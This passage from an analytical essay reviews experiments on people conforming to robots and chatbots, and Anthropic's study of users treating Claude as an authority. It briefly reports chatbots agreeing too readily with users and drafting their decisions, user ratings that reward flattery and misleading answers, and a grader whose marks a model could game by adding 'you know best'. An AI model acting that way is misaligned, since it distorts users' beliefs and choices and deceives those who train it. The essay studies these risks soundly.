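If users mainly defer to a chatbot, they should accept its criticism and go on trusting it, whereas if they mainly enjoy being agreed with, they should resist the criticism and think less of the chatbot. People trusted the critical adviser less, which fits the second explanation. But three-quarters of those it criticised apologised or admitted fault in their letters, so many of them may have accepted a verdict they did not like. We cannot tell how many had changed their minds and how many had felt guilty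 all along, because we do not know what they thought beforehand.

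## Going along with a machine that is wrong

A user's deference to a machine is easier to see when the machine contradicts her than when it flatters her. Researchers have set up such disagreements with groups of robots and, more recently, with language models.

### When following wrong advice is a mistake

People who follow wrong advice don't necessarily trust the adviser too much. A patient who always takes her doctor's advice will take it even when the doctor is mistaken, but may still end up healthier than if she had diagnosed herself. To measure how deference affects accuracy, researchers compare how often people are right without advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. They also need to know how often the adviser is right, because that determines whether the gains from correct advice outweigh the losses from wrong advice.

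Suppose Nadia answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. She gets 80 right on her own, a program gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The questions then divide as follows.

| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia right | 56 | 24 |
| Nadia wrong | 14 | 6 |

Nadia and the program disagree on 38 questions, and Nadia is right on 24 of those. She gets 80 right if she ignores the program but only 70 if she always switches to its answer, so always deferring would be over-trust.

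If the figures are reversed, so that Nadia gets 70 right and the program 80, they still disagree on 38 questions, but the program is right on 24 of them. Always deferring raises her score from 70 to 80. It also means she accepts all 20 of the program's mistakes, including 14 on questions she would have got right. An experimenter who looked only at those 20 questions would see her accuracy fall from 70% to zero. Yet deferring is her best policy unless she can tell which of the program's answers are wrong.

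Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, use two measures of whether people can tell good advice from bad. The first is how often people who are wrong switch when the adviser is right, and the second is how often people who are right keep their answer when the adviser is wrong. Someone who switches in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will score 60% on the first and 40% on the second. These scores add up to 100%, so a total above 100% indicates some ability to tell the difference.

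Nadia can over-trust the program by overrating it or by underrating herself. Suppose she is right 80% of the time but thinks she is right only 60% of the time. If she correctly believes that the program is right 70% of the time, she will defer to it, and her accuracy will fall from 80% to 70%. To detect this, researchers have to ask people to estimate their own accuracy as well as the machine's.

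### Robots that agree on a wrong answer

Asch's participants often went along with a group of people who named the wrong line. Several teams have repeated the experiment with robots in place of the group. *A peer pressure experiment* (Brandstetter, Racz and colleagues, 2014) found that people conformed to human peers but not to robots.

*Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016), by the same team, describes the procedure. Four people or four humanoid robots answered aloud before the participant did. In one task, the four all chose the wrong line. In the other, each gave the past tense of a different verb, always with the regular "-ed" ending, and the researchers wanted to know whether the participant would then say "dived" instead of "dove". They had expected the robots to have some influence, partly because of the Stanford experiments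 on politeness towards computers.

Participants who disagreed with the robots had to say so aloud in front of them, so they could have given way to be accepted. They could also have given way because they took the robots' answers as evidence. The robots had no significant influence for either reason.

Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues tested adults and children in *Children conform, adults resist* (2018). According to Gizmodo, 60 adults judged lines alone, with three other people or with three small humanoid robots, and the other people and the robots gave a wrong answer in two of every three tests. The adults often conformed to the people but not to the robots. Discover's *Children Give in to Robot Peer Pressure* reports that the researchers also tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 with the robots, and that the robots influenced them.

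Discover also reports that 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer. That isn't the share of children who conformed, or how often they did. With three lines to choose from, as in Asch's task, about half of careless mistakes would match by chance. The experiment didn't include children answering alongside people, so we don't know whether children would have conformed more to people. The children may have wanted to fit in with the robots, or assumed that robots are good at measuring things.

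Adults may have resisted because they could see that the robots were wrong. Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, therefore used a game with no obvious right answer. Thirty people played it with three MyKeepon robots, which are snowman-shaped and 15 centimetres tall. A round went as follows:

1. **First choice.** The participant received a word, such as "irony", and privately chose the picture that fitted it best from six.
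2. **The others' choices.** For half of the participants, a shared screen showed how many players had chosen each picture, without naming them. The other half saw only the pictures.
3. **Final choice.** Participants could change their answer.
4. **Result.** The game revealed the correct picture and showed everyone's final choice by name.

In six of the 20 rounds, all three robots chose the same picture, which differed from the participant's. Participants who couldn't see the robots' choices switched to that picture 6% of the time, while those who could see them switched 29% of the time. At first they conformed about as often as Asch's participants had, but many stopped after the robots got answers wrong.

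This decline suggests that participants had treated the robots' choices as evidence. Someone who wanted the robots' approval would have had the same reason to conform after a mistake as before it. But all participants made their final choices publicly, so the experiment can't rule out some social pressure. It also doesn't demonstrate over-trust. The researchers arranged for the robots to be right in three of the six rounds and the participant in the other three, so a participant who always switched would have done as well as one who never did.

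### Following a robot through smoke

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the best-known case of apparent over-trust in a robot. Each participant first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. Then, in a staged fire, artificial smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 participants followed the robot's directions to an exit they had not used before, instead of leaving through the door they had come in by.

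In further small tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

Participants were probably not seeking the robot's approval while they thought the building was on fire. They could reasonably have assumed that an emergency robot knew of a nearer or safer exit, and the exit in the main experiment was not obviously a bad choice. Trusting a robot that had just lost its way is harder to justify, and the dark room is the strongest evidence that people trusted the robot too much.

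However, the participants were in a university building with experimenters nearby. Some may have guessed that the fire was part of the study and followed the robot because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. A comparison with an illuminated arrow pointing the same way would have helped. If people had followed the arrow just as readily, their behaviour would have had little to do with the robot.

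### Moral dilemmas, aloud and in writing

The robot experiments mostly recorded only public answers. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, collected a spoken answer and a written one for every question, which makes it possible to see whether people meant what they said. The team works at a laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank. It gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several, and divided them into four groups:

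- **Human majority.** The participant joined a video call with six accomplices and spoke third from last.
- **Plain AI.** A synthetic voice, which participants took for an autonomous AI, gave its answer first.
- **AI with reasons.** The voice also gave a justification of one or two sentences.
- **Control.** Participants answered without hearing anyone else's view.

In 12 of the dilemmas, the accomplices or the AI gave an answer that most people would find objectionable. Participants responded aloud and then filled in an individual form.

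With the human majority, 56.15% of spoken answers differed from what the participant wrote on the form. The figure was 2.6% for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8% for the plain AI. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the human group exerted strong normative influence and the AI almost none. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me?", and said a crowd might judge them.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because participants in one group were opposed by six people, while those in the other groups were opposed by a single machine. Six AI voices might have produced more pressure. But the gap between 56% and 3% is so wide that the number of opponents is unlikely to explain all of it.

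Venerina and colleagues also conclude that the AI with reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, and that it changed their private opinions. Both conclusions are much less certain. They say they took their reference answers from the control group, which had nobody to conform to, yet they count answers close to the reference as conformist. Either the description is mistaken or the score measures independence. The written answers also can't show a change of opinion by themselves, because the researchers didn't ask participants for their views before the AI spoke. Someone who disagreed with the AI throughout would also have given the same answer aloud and on paper.

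The interviews do suggest that the AI's reasons mattered. People who had heard only the plain AI, which gave no reasons, tended to dismiss it as soulless or badly trained. Some who had heard its reasons credited it with a better knowledge of ethics, and one agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. That participant deferred to the AI in belief but still felt that the final decision was their own.

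### One AI or several

Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether a group of AIs is more persuasive than one. In their study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. They gave an answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs with an explanation from each, and answered again.

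Every AI was right 70% of the time, while participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, so participants had good reason to defer somewhat. On the income and dating tasks, three AIs made participants' answers three or four percentage points more accurate than one AI did, but five were no better than one.

Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. Tsuchiya and Baba's two measures add up to between 98% and 120% across the three tasks and three panel sizes, and they would add up to 100% if participants had switched indiscriminately. Participants gained from the advice mostly because it was better than their own judgement, not because they picked out the correct parts.

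The table shows how people responded to three AIs when all of them agreed and when one dissented.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a unanimous panel | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Switched to a majority of two | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Kept a correct answer against a unanimous panel | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a correct answer against a majority of two | 60% | 75% | 65% |

When the panel was unanimous and wrong, most people who had been right changed their minds. This looks like conformity, but a statistician would also give more weight to a unanimous panel. Suppose that the AIs make their mistakes independently. Three of them agree on the right answer with a probability of 0.7³, or 0.343, and on the wrong one with a probability of 0.3³, or 0.027. The chance that a unanimous panel is right is therefore:

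0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 93%

When a panel splits two to one, the majority has only a 70% chance of being right, the same as a single AI. It is therefore sensible to switch to a unanimous panel's answer twice as often.

By the same calculation, four AIs against one are as likely to be right as three against none, because the dissenter cancels out one of the four. But people switched to a majority of four out of five in only 74%, 38% and 42% of cases on the three tasks, less often than to three out of three. They seem to have given unanimity extra weight. The comparison is rough, because different people saw the two panel sizes, and the AIs probably shared some mistakes, having learned from the same data.

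People felt little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. They rated the AIs' intelligence much higher, but this doesn't fully explain how often they switched, since they rated the AIs as smarter in the reoffending task than in the dating task but switched no more often. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people kept to their own judgement because so much was at stake for the defendant.

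Another 88 people saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational style. They switched about as often as people who saw plain AIs: 63% against 64% for income, 41% against 40% for reoffending, and 52% against 45% for dating. None of the differences was significant. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but its results are consistent with the studies in which people trusted human-like chatbots no more in practice.

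Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could cheaply create an artificial majority by running many copies of an AI. Designers have already tried a version of this. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a system in which a second AI agent joins the conversation and is persuaded alongside the user, in the hope that the user will follow its example.

### An assistant with hidden instructions

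The panels gave advice whether people wanted it or not, but most people use a chatbot by choice. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested what people do with a chatbot's answers. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

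In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a panel beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
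|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning.

The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence. The wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, so some participants would have given it without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If having the chat available made no difference on those puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528) on the puzzles where people read it.

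Participants may also have been right to defer, given what they knew. The assistant was right half the time, which was slightly better than the average participant. People with access to it got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. Participants had no reason to suspect the hidden instructions, and many probably knew ChatGPT as a fairly reliable source. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

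The strongest reason to call it over-trust is that these answers are easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two cost $1.20 together. A participant can find the error with a few seconds of addition, without having to decide whether to believe ChatGPT or herself.

Shaw and Nave can't directly observe whether participants did such checks, so they count every wrong answer that a participant followed as surrender. Across all three experiments, participants surrendered in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted the assistant and it was wrong. In another 19.7%, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. But the surrender figure would also include someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw that ChatGPT gave the same answer.

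Access to the assistant also raised people's confidence in their answers, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the assistant had given them more wrong answers. People who worked alone were already overconfident, since they got only 45.8% right. So these participants, on average, deferred for some reason other than underrating their own ability. They seem to have rated their own ability highly and ChatGPT's even higher.

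Participants had little reason to follow the assistant's advice out of politeness, because they entered their answers in the survey and could reject the advice without saying so in the chat. In another experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
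|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one puzzle without the assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People rejected twice as many wrong answers when they had a reason to be careful and could see that the assistant made mistakes. But in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a prize for accuracy more than doubled conformity, apparently because students felt obliged to their teammates, whereas there is no sign that people felt obliged to ChatGPT.

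However, payment and feedback didn't clearly make people less vulnerable to wrong advice. People who received them also did much better on the puzzle without the assistant, so wrong advice still left them 19 points below what they could do alone, compared with 12 points in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant. But much of the improvement may have come from trying harder. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

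### Calling the machine advanced

If people follow machines because they think the machines know better, they should be more likely to follow the same advice when the machine is described more impressively. *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* (Chu, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 42 students from computer science courses.

Each student took part in a practice job interview. A few days later, the students rated some of their own answers for conciseness and anxiety on scales from 0 to 100. Half then read that they had been assessed by a "basic" AI model that a graduate student had built from 150 interviews. The rest read that the model was an "advanced" one from Meta, trained on 63 million news articles. In fact, human coders had produced all the assessments in the same way. After seeing the assessments, the students rated themselves again.

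Students who thought the AI was advanced moved their self-ratings further towards the AI's ratings (*p* = 0.004) and ended up closer to them (*p* = 0.007). They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it, but these two results are weaker and, with six comparisons made, could be due to chance. The students did not report significantly more trust in the advanced system, though a study with 21 people in each group could easily miss a difference.

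This is one of the few experiments in which a machine's standing affected how people judged themselves. Chu and colleagues don't report whether students' opinions of themselves went up or down, so the experiment isn't evidence of self-deprecation. A student who accepted the machine's judgment that she had sounded less anxious than she thought would have been deferring to it and thinking better of herself.

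It was also reasonable for the students to follow the "advanced" model more. The description was false, but a model with more data and better engineers behind it is usually more accurate. The feedback was good under both descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether an impressive description makes people accept bad advice.

A job title gives less information about an AI's accuracy than a technical description does, so it is a better test of whether people respond to rank itself. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compared modest titles such as "assistant" with grander ones such as "manager", "teacher" and "analyst" in a series of studies with about 300 people each. People were more willing to use an AI with a grander title for everyday tasks and tutoring, but they preferred the humbler title for managing credit, which they considered the most critical task.

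The reversal counts against the idea that people defer to high-ranking machines because they feel inferior to them, since the grander title should then help most where people feel least sure of themselves. Yanit suggests that people protect their own status by thinking less of a high-ranking machine. A simpler explanation is that they want help with their credit but also want to make the decisions themselves, as "assistant" implies they will and "manager" doesn't. Being willing to use a service is also different from following its advice. Yanit cites earlier research by Jeon in which a higher title also made people more willing to follow an AI's recommendations, though people who are willing to follow advice may not do so.

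### Effort, fluency and a good record

People can accept a machine's mistakes without regarding it as a person or as their superior, most obviously to save effort. Suppose it takes a minute to check an answer. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who checks everything will spend an average of 20 minutes for each mistake she finds, compared with two minutes if it is right half the time. Someone who doesn't check a reliable assistant's answers about films may just prefer to spend the time on something else, although she would be unwise to treat a drug dose the same way.

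Shaw and Nave's results partly support this explanation. Across their experiments, wrong advice did less harm to people who enjoy thinking hard, and payment made people more careful. But in an experiment with 485 people, a 30-second limit on each puzzle did not make participants consult the assistant more often (49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9% without a limit) or follow more of its wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6%). If people used it mainly to save time, we might have expected them to rely on it more when time was short. But typing a question and reading the reply also take time, so the limit may have discouraged them from asking.

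Fluent explanations could make a wrong answer look right. The assistant in those experiments always explained its answers, so we don't know how people would have treated a bare number. Venerina and colleagues compared an AI with and without reasons and report that people conformed more when it gave reasons, but their scoring is unclear, so this result is hard to rely on. People who find an explanation persuasive may also be responding to its argument rather than its style. Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants explanations that are equally fluent but irrelevant to the answer.

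People probably go along with a machine that is wrong mainly because it has a good record. The players in the picture game conformed less once the robots had made mistakes, and participants rejected more of ChatGPT's wrong answers when they learned how they were doing. The main exception is the staged fire, where people followed a robot that had just performed badly, but they had little time to think and no better guide.

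People rely on things with a good record even when those things have no social presence, such as Deutsch and Gerard's measuring instrument. The experiments with ChatGPT did not compare it with anything of this kind. Shaw and Nave could have given some participants the same right and wrong answers in a printed answer key with a reputation for accuracy. If those participants had followed the key as often as others followed the chatbot, there would be no need to explain the mistakes by the chatbot's manner or by how participants saw themselves in comparison with it.

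## Users who treat a chatbot as their superior

Some people tell a chatbot outright in everyday use that it ranks above them, although those who followed ChatGPT's wrong answers in the laboratory gave little sign of feeling inferior to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such statements in about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They use the term "authority projection" for treating a chatbot as an authority whose judgement ranks above one's own.

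These users were asking about their own marriages, money and health, so they had more at stake than someone guessing the population of Colombia. But the researchers could not vary the conditions or ask the users questions.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

To protect users' privacy, Sharma and colleagues had language models do the reading:

1. **Screening.** Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. It kept 110,233, or about 7%.
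2. **Rating.** Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales, one of which was authority projection.
3. **Describing.** The same model wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. **Grouping.** Software grouped similar descriptions into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster. The quotations in these summaries are illustrative and do not reproduce users' exact words.

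To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations, which users had shared with Anthropic through a feedback button. Across all seven scales, Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Authority projection was among the scales with the highest agreement.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of the person unless the person chose "severe". A check on 50 conversations is also too small to detect the low error rates that matter when a behaviour is rare. If Opus wrongly rated one in 1,000 of the screened conversations as severe, that would add about 110 false cases, and it found only about 380 severe cases of authority projection in total.

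### From "you're the expert" to "I submit"

The table gives the four levels with examples from the paper. The frequencies come from Anthropic's January 2026 summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*.

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or peer | "I disagree. Here's why..." | Over 99% |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on some subject | "you're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
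| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than the user | "you know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

About 0.6% of conversations showed some authority projection, nearly all of it mild. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* classed a similar share of conversations, 0.4%, as deferential in tone, although the two studies used different definitions.

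Opus rated conversations under instructions to count only explicit statements that the AI ranks higher, and to ignore politeness, requests for approval and even a habit of following every suggestion. Suppose Tom writes, "You know better than me about tax," and then checks the answer with his accountant. Ruth never writes anything like that, but she asks Claude what to text her sister 20 times a day and sends whatever it drafts. Only Tom's conversation would count, as mild authority projection, even though Ruth is the one who defers in practice.

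Severe cases were more than twice as common as moderate ones on this scale. On the other six, severe cases were the rarest, as we would expect if people slid gradually from respect into submission. This scale probably differs because its instructions count titles such as "master" and "sovereign" as severe, so a user who opens with "Master, may I ask a question?" can be rated severe without ever having been moderately deferential.

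The figures also count conversations, not people, so the roughly 380 severe cases could come from 380 users or from a few dozen who call Claude "Master" every day.

### Mentors, masters and gods

Sharma and colleagues sorted 539 moderate and severe conversations by the role that the user gave Claude. From most to least common, the roles were:

- **Expert, mentor or adviser.** Users called Claude "Sensei", "Maestro" or "mentor" and asked it to direct their careers, relationships and other major decisions.
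- **Subordinate.** Here the user was the dominant one, and made Claude use deferential titles or act out obedience.
- **Owner or master.** Users described themselves as servants, pets or property, and asked permission to eat or sleep.
- **Spiritual or divine being.** Users addressed Claude as "goddess" or "Lord" and asked it for messages from beyond.
- **Parent or partner.** Users called Claude "Daddy", "Mommy" or "husband" and themselves "little one".

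The second most common role among the supposed cases of authority projection consists of mistakes, because Opus was instructed to rate conversations as "none" if the user was the superior. The "master" group may also contain mistakes. Its summary mentions 15 to 20 cases with phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in computer code or in Claude's replies, where the master was presumably the user.

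Some of the correctly classified users praised Claude and also belittled themselves. One summary describes people who called themselves "useless without Master". We don't know how common this self-deprecation was, because the scale doesn't separate it from deference.

We also don't know how many users meant what they said. The instructions for several of the other scales exclude role-play, but those for authority projection don't. The summaries mention creative role-play and "pet-play", a game in which one adult acts as another's animal, and describe users who wanted Claude to "discipline" or "punish" them. Someone who submits in a game like this may have written the rules herself, and can end it by closing the window. The summary of one cluster of users who treated Claude as a romantic partner notes that more than half explicitly called the relationship real. We would learn much more from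 a similar count of the users who called Claude "Master" than from the title itself.

Convention may explain other cases. "Sensei" and "Shifu" are ordinary ways to address a teacher in Japanese and Chinese, and a user may type them as automatically as an English speaker types "please".

Games and manners probably don't explain all of the deference, since the summaries also describe users deferring about money, relationships and physical safety. But even users who sounded emphatically deferential did not always defer in practice. In one moderate cluster, whose summary includes the phrase "your decisions are ORDERS", many users still pushed back on recommendations or corrected Claude's mistakes.

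### When deference does harm

Sharma and colleagues studied authority projection as a possible cause of what they call disempowerment. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrubland, although it shelters endangered species. It could also pressure her into putting the economy first even though she cares more about nature. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time and submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates her position.

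Deference alone does none of this. Sharma and colleagues point out that children appropriately defer to their parents and patients to their doctors, and that some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. Their concern is whether the person ends up with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really her own. They also think losing a skill can be harmless, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to live as she wants.

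Disempowerment in this sense is broader than over-trust. Suppose a father asks Claude which of two jobs to take, and it recommends the higher-paying one. If he values evenings with his children more than money but accepts the advice anyway, he has been disempowered, even if everything Claude told him was true.

Conversations seldom reveal what people value, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for value judgements taken from the chatbot in one in 2,100, and for actions that conflict with the user's values in one in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

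They also looked for signs of actual harm. For beliefs, this meant that a user had acted on something false or said they were newly convinced of it. For actions, it meant that a user regretted something they had done under Claude's influence. They found signs of false beliefs in roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) and of regretted actions in roughly 270 (0.018%). In a typical case of regret, someone sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later complained that "it wasn't me". They found no cases of harm to value judgements.

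These figures are probably too low, as Sharma and colleagues note, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

### Does authority projection lead to harm?

Conversations with more authority projection were more likely to have at least moderate potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with at least that much potential, signs of actual harm also became more common as authority projection increased. The researchers examined three other possible risk factors in the same way: emotional attachment, dependence on the AI, and being in a vulnerable state. Of the four, authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actual harm.

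We would expect this if ranking a chatbot above oneself led people to trust it too much. However, the link with potential harm arises partly because the definitions of the two ratings overlap. A statement such as "I trust your judgment more than mine" is a mark of severe potential for borrowed value judgements, and the instructions for authority projection list "I trust your judgment over mine", so a single sentence can raise both ratings.

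The link with actual harm is more informative, but it also depends on what users choose to write. Someone who tells a chatbot "you're always right" is probably more likely to tell it "you've opened my eyes" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". A user who says less might be harmed just as often without the conversation showing it. Long conversations also give people more opportunities to say these things, so researchers should at least compare conversations of similar length.

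Even if the link is real, authority projection may be the result rather than the cause. A man who thinks his neighbours are spying on him may start calling Claude his guide only after it has confirmed his suspicions. Or a crisis may make someone both more willing to submit and more likely to make decisions she will regret. Also, only about 560 conversations had moderate or severe authority projection, including the misclassified ones, and only some of those had enough potential for harm to enter the second comparison.

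Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to find out whether deference harms them. They could ask users after a conversation whether they had meant what they said, then check a month later which advice the users had followed and whether they were glad they did.

### What users thought of the conversations

To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them, and did so more often when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions out of line with the user's values.

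This resembles the experiments in which people preferred a chatbot that took their side. Claude most often risked distorting people's beliefs by agreeing with them too readily. But these ratings are for conversations with potential for disempowerment, not those with authority projection, so they don't show that people enjoy submitting to a machine.

Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because the researchers counted such cases only if the user expressed regret. More worryingly, users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Training on users' ratings can reward flattery, and this result suggests that it could also reward misleading people who never find out.

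The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, especially after May 2025. Authority projection rose less. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possibility is that as Claude improved, fewer people rated conversations to complain about bad code, which left a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

### Who did the study

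*Who's in Charge?* was presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but outsiders cannot inspect the private conversations it is based on. Mrinank Sharma, who designed and ran the analysis, and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic, while the two supervisors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, came from outside the company. Anthropic's own models also did the screening, rating and summarising.

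Anthropic published results that reflect badly on its product, and the team released its instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots. The company's interests are more likely to have affected how it interpreted the results. It says users were "not being passively manipulated", since they had asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, but adds that Claude complied when it could have redirected them.

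*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) puts more of the responsibility on design. It argues that popular chatbots answer in ways that "project authority and objectivity", and that conversation itself encourages people to treat a chatbot as a competent partner even when they know it is a machine. The two accounts are compatible, since a user may ask for a ruling both because she wants one and because every previous answer sounded like one.

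*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) adds that seeming human is not enough to make people defer. The step-by-step reasoning that some chatbots display before they answer makes a chatbot look like a thinking being, but the paper argues that people defer to it because they also consider it authoritative and superior. This argument is theoretical and the paper does not test it, but it fits the Claude conversations, where the most common role was expert, and the population quiz, where taking advice was associated with seeing the chatbot as intelligent rather than as having feelings.

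### Oracles on other chatbots

The closest comparison from outside Anthropic is *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who treat language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. It measures what people ask for, whether or not they call the chatbot their superior. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace, this use increased between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users.

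The team also built a tool that 52 people used to donate their chatbot histories, 140,000 prompts in total, and found similar trends. The participants were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and said they were dissatisfied when the tool showed them. Fifty-two volunteers are too few to represent users in general. But if people can hand over personal decisions without noticing, a search for phrases like "you know better than me" will miss many of them.

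This doesn't show that oracle users trust chatbots too much, since there is often no correct answer to whether someone should leave a partner. Their dissatisfaction is better evidence of a problem, because it suggests they were using the chatbot in a way they would not have chosen.

### What a model should do when a user defers

Some guidance from developers applies to these users. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's January 2026 statement of how the model should behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection and asks Claude to encourage independent thinking. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 tells its models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on them. Both documents address reliance more directly than status, so it is somewhat unclear how a model should respond to a user who calls it "Master" but does not depend on it.

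Sharma and colleagues describe the options more concretely in their instructions for grading replies. A model can correct a false belief, admit that it doesn't know, or offer several points of view. It can ask what matters most to the user, check whether she wants an opinion, or say that the decision is hers. Such replies would not always be an improvement. A person with good reason to defer may just want an answer, and Sharma and colleagues say that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before her independence.

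They also tested whether ordinary training would teach a model to reply this way. Companies often train chatbots with a preference model, a second model that scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers took 360 invented conversations designed to prompt a model to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones. A company that wants its model to leave decisions with the user will therefore probably have to train it specifically to do so.

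*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that the models it tested scored relatively low on giving information in a way that preserves the user's autonomy. However, it tested them through programming interfaces, and some chat products have modes for learners or children that might do better. Every model failed every time on a measure of whether models intrude on people's planning, but the paper says this may reflect a fault in the scoring.

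Other proposals are aimed at users. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets people reflect on how they use Claude. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) suggests that teaching people how language models work may make them less likely to treat one as a "sentient authority". This is plausible but untested, and the paper matched its lessons to the problems only after the Claude study. Such lessons might work better on users who see a chatbot as a "goddess" than on those who see it as a "mentor", since someone can know that a program has no feelings and still think it gives better career advice than she could give herself.

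Developers will need a reliable way to measure whatever they decide to train. In the preference-model test, the grader sometimes gave different marks to replies with identical advice, just because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A model trained with that grader could learn to end every instruction with "you know best", and its users might go on following the instructions as before.
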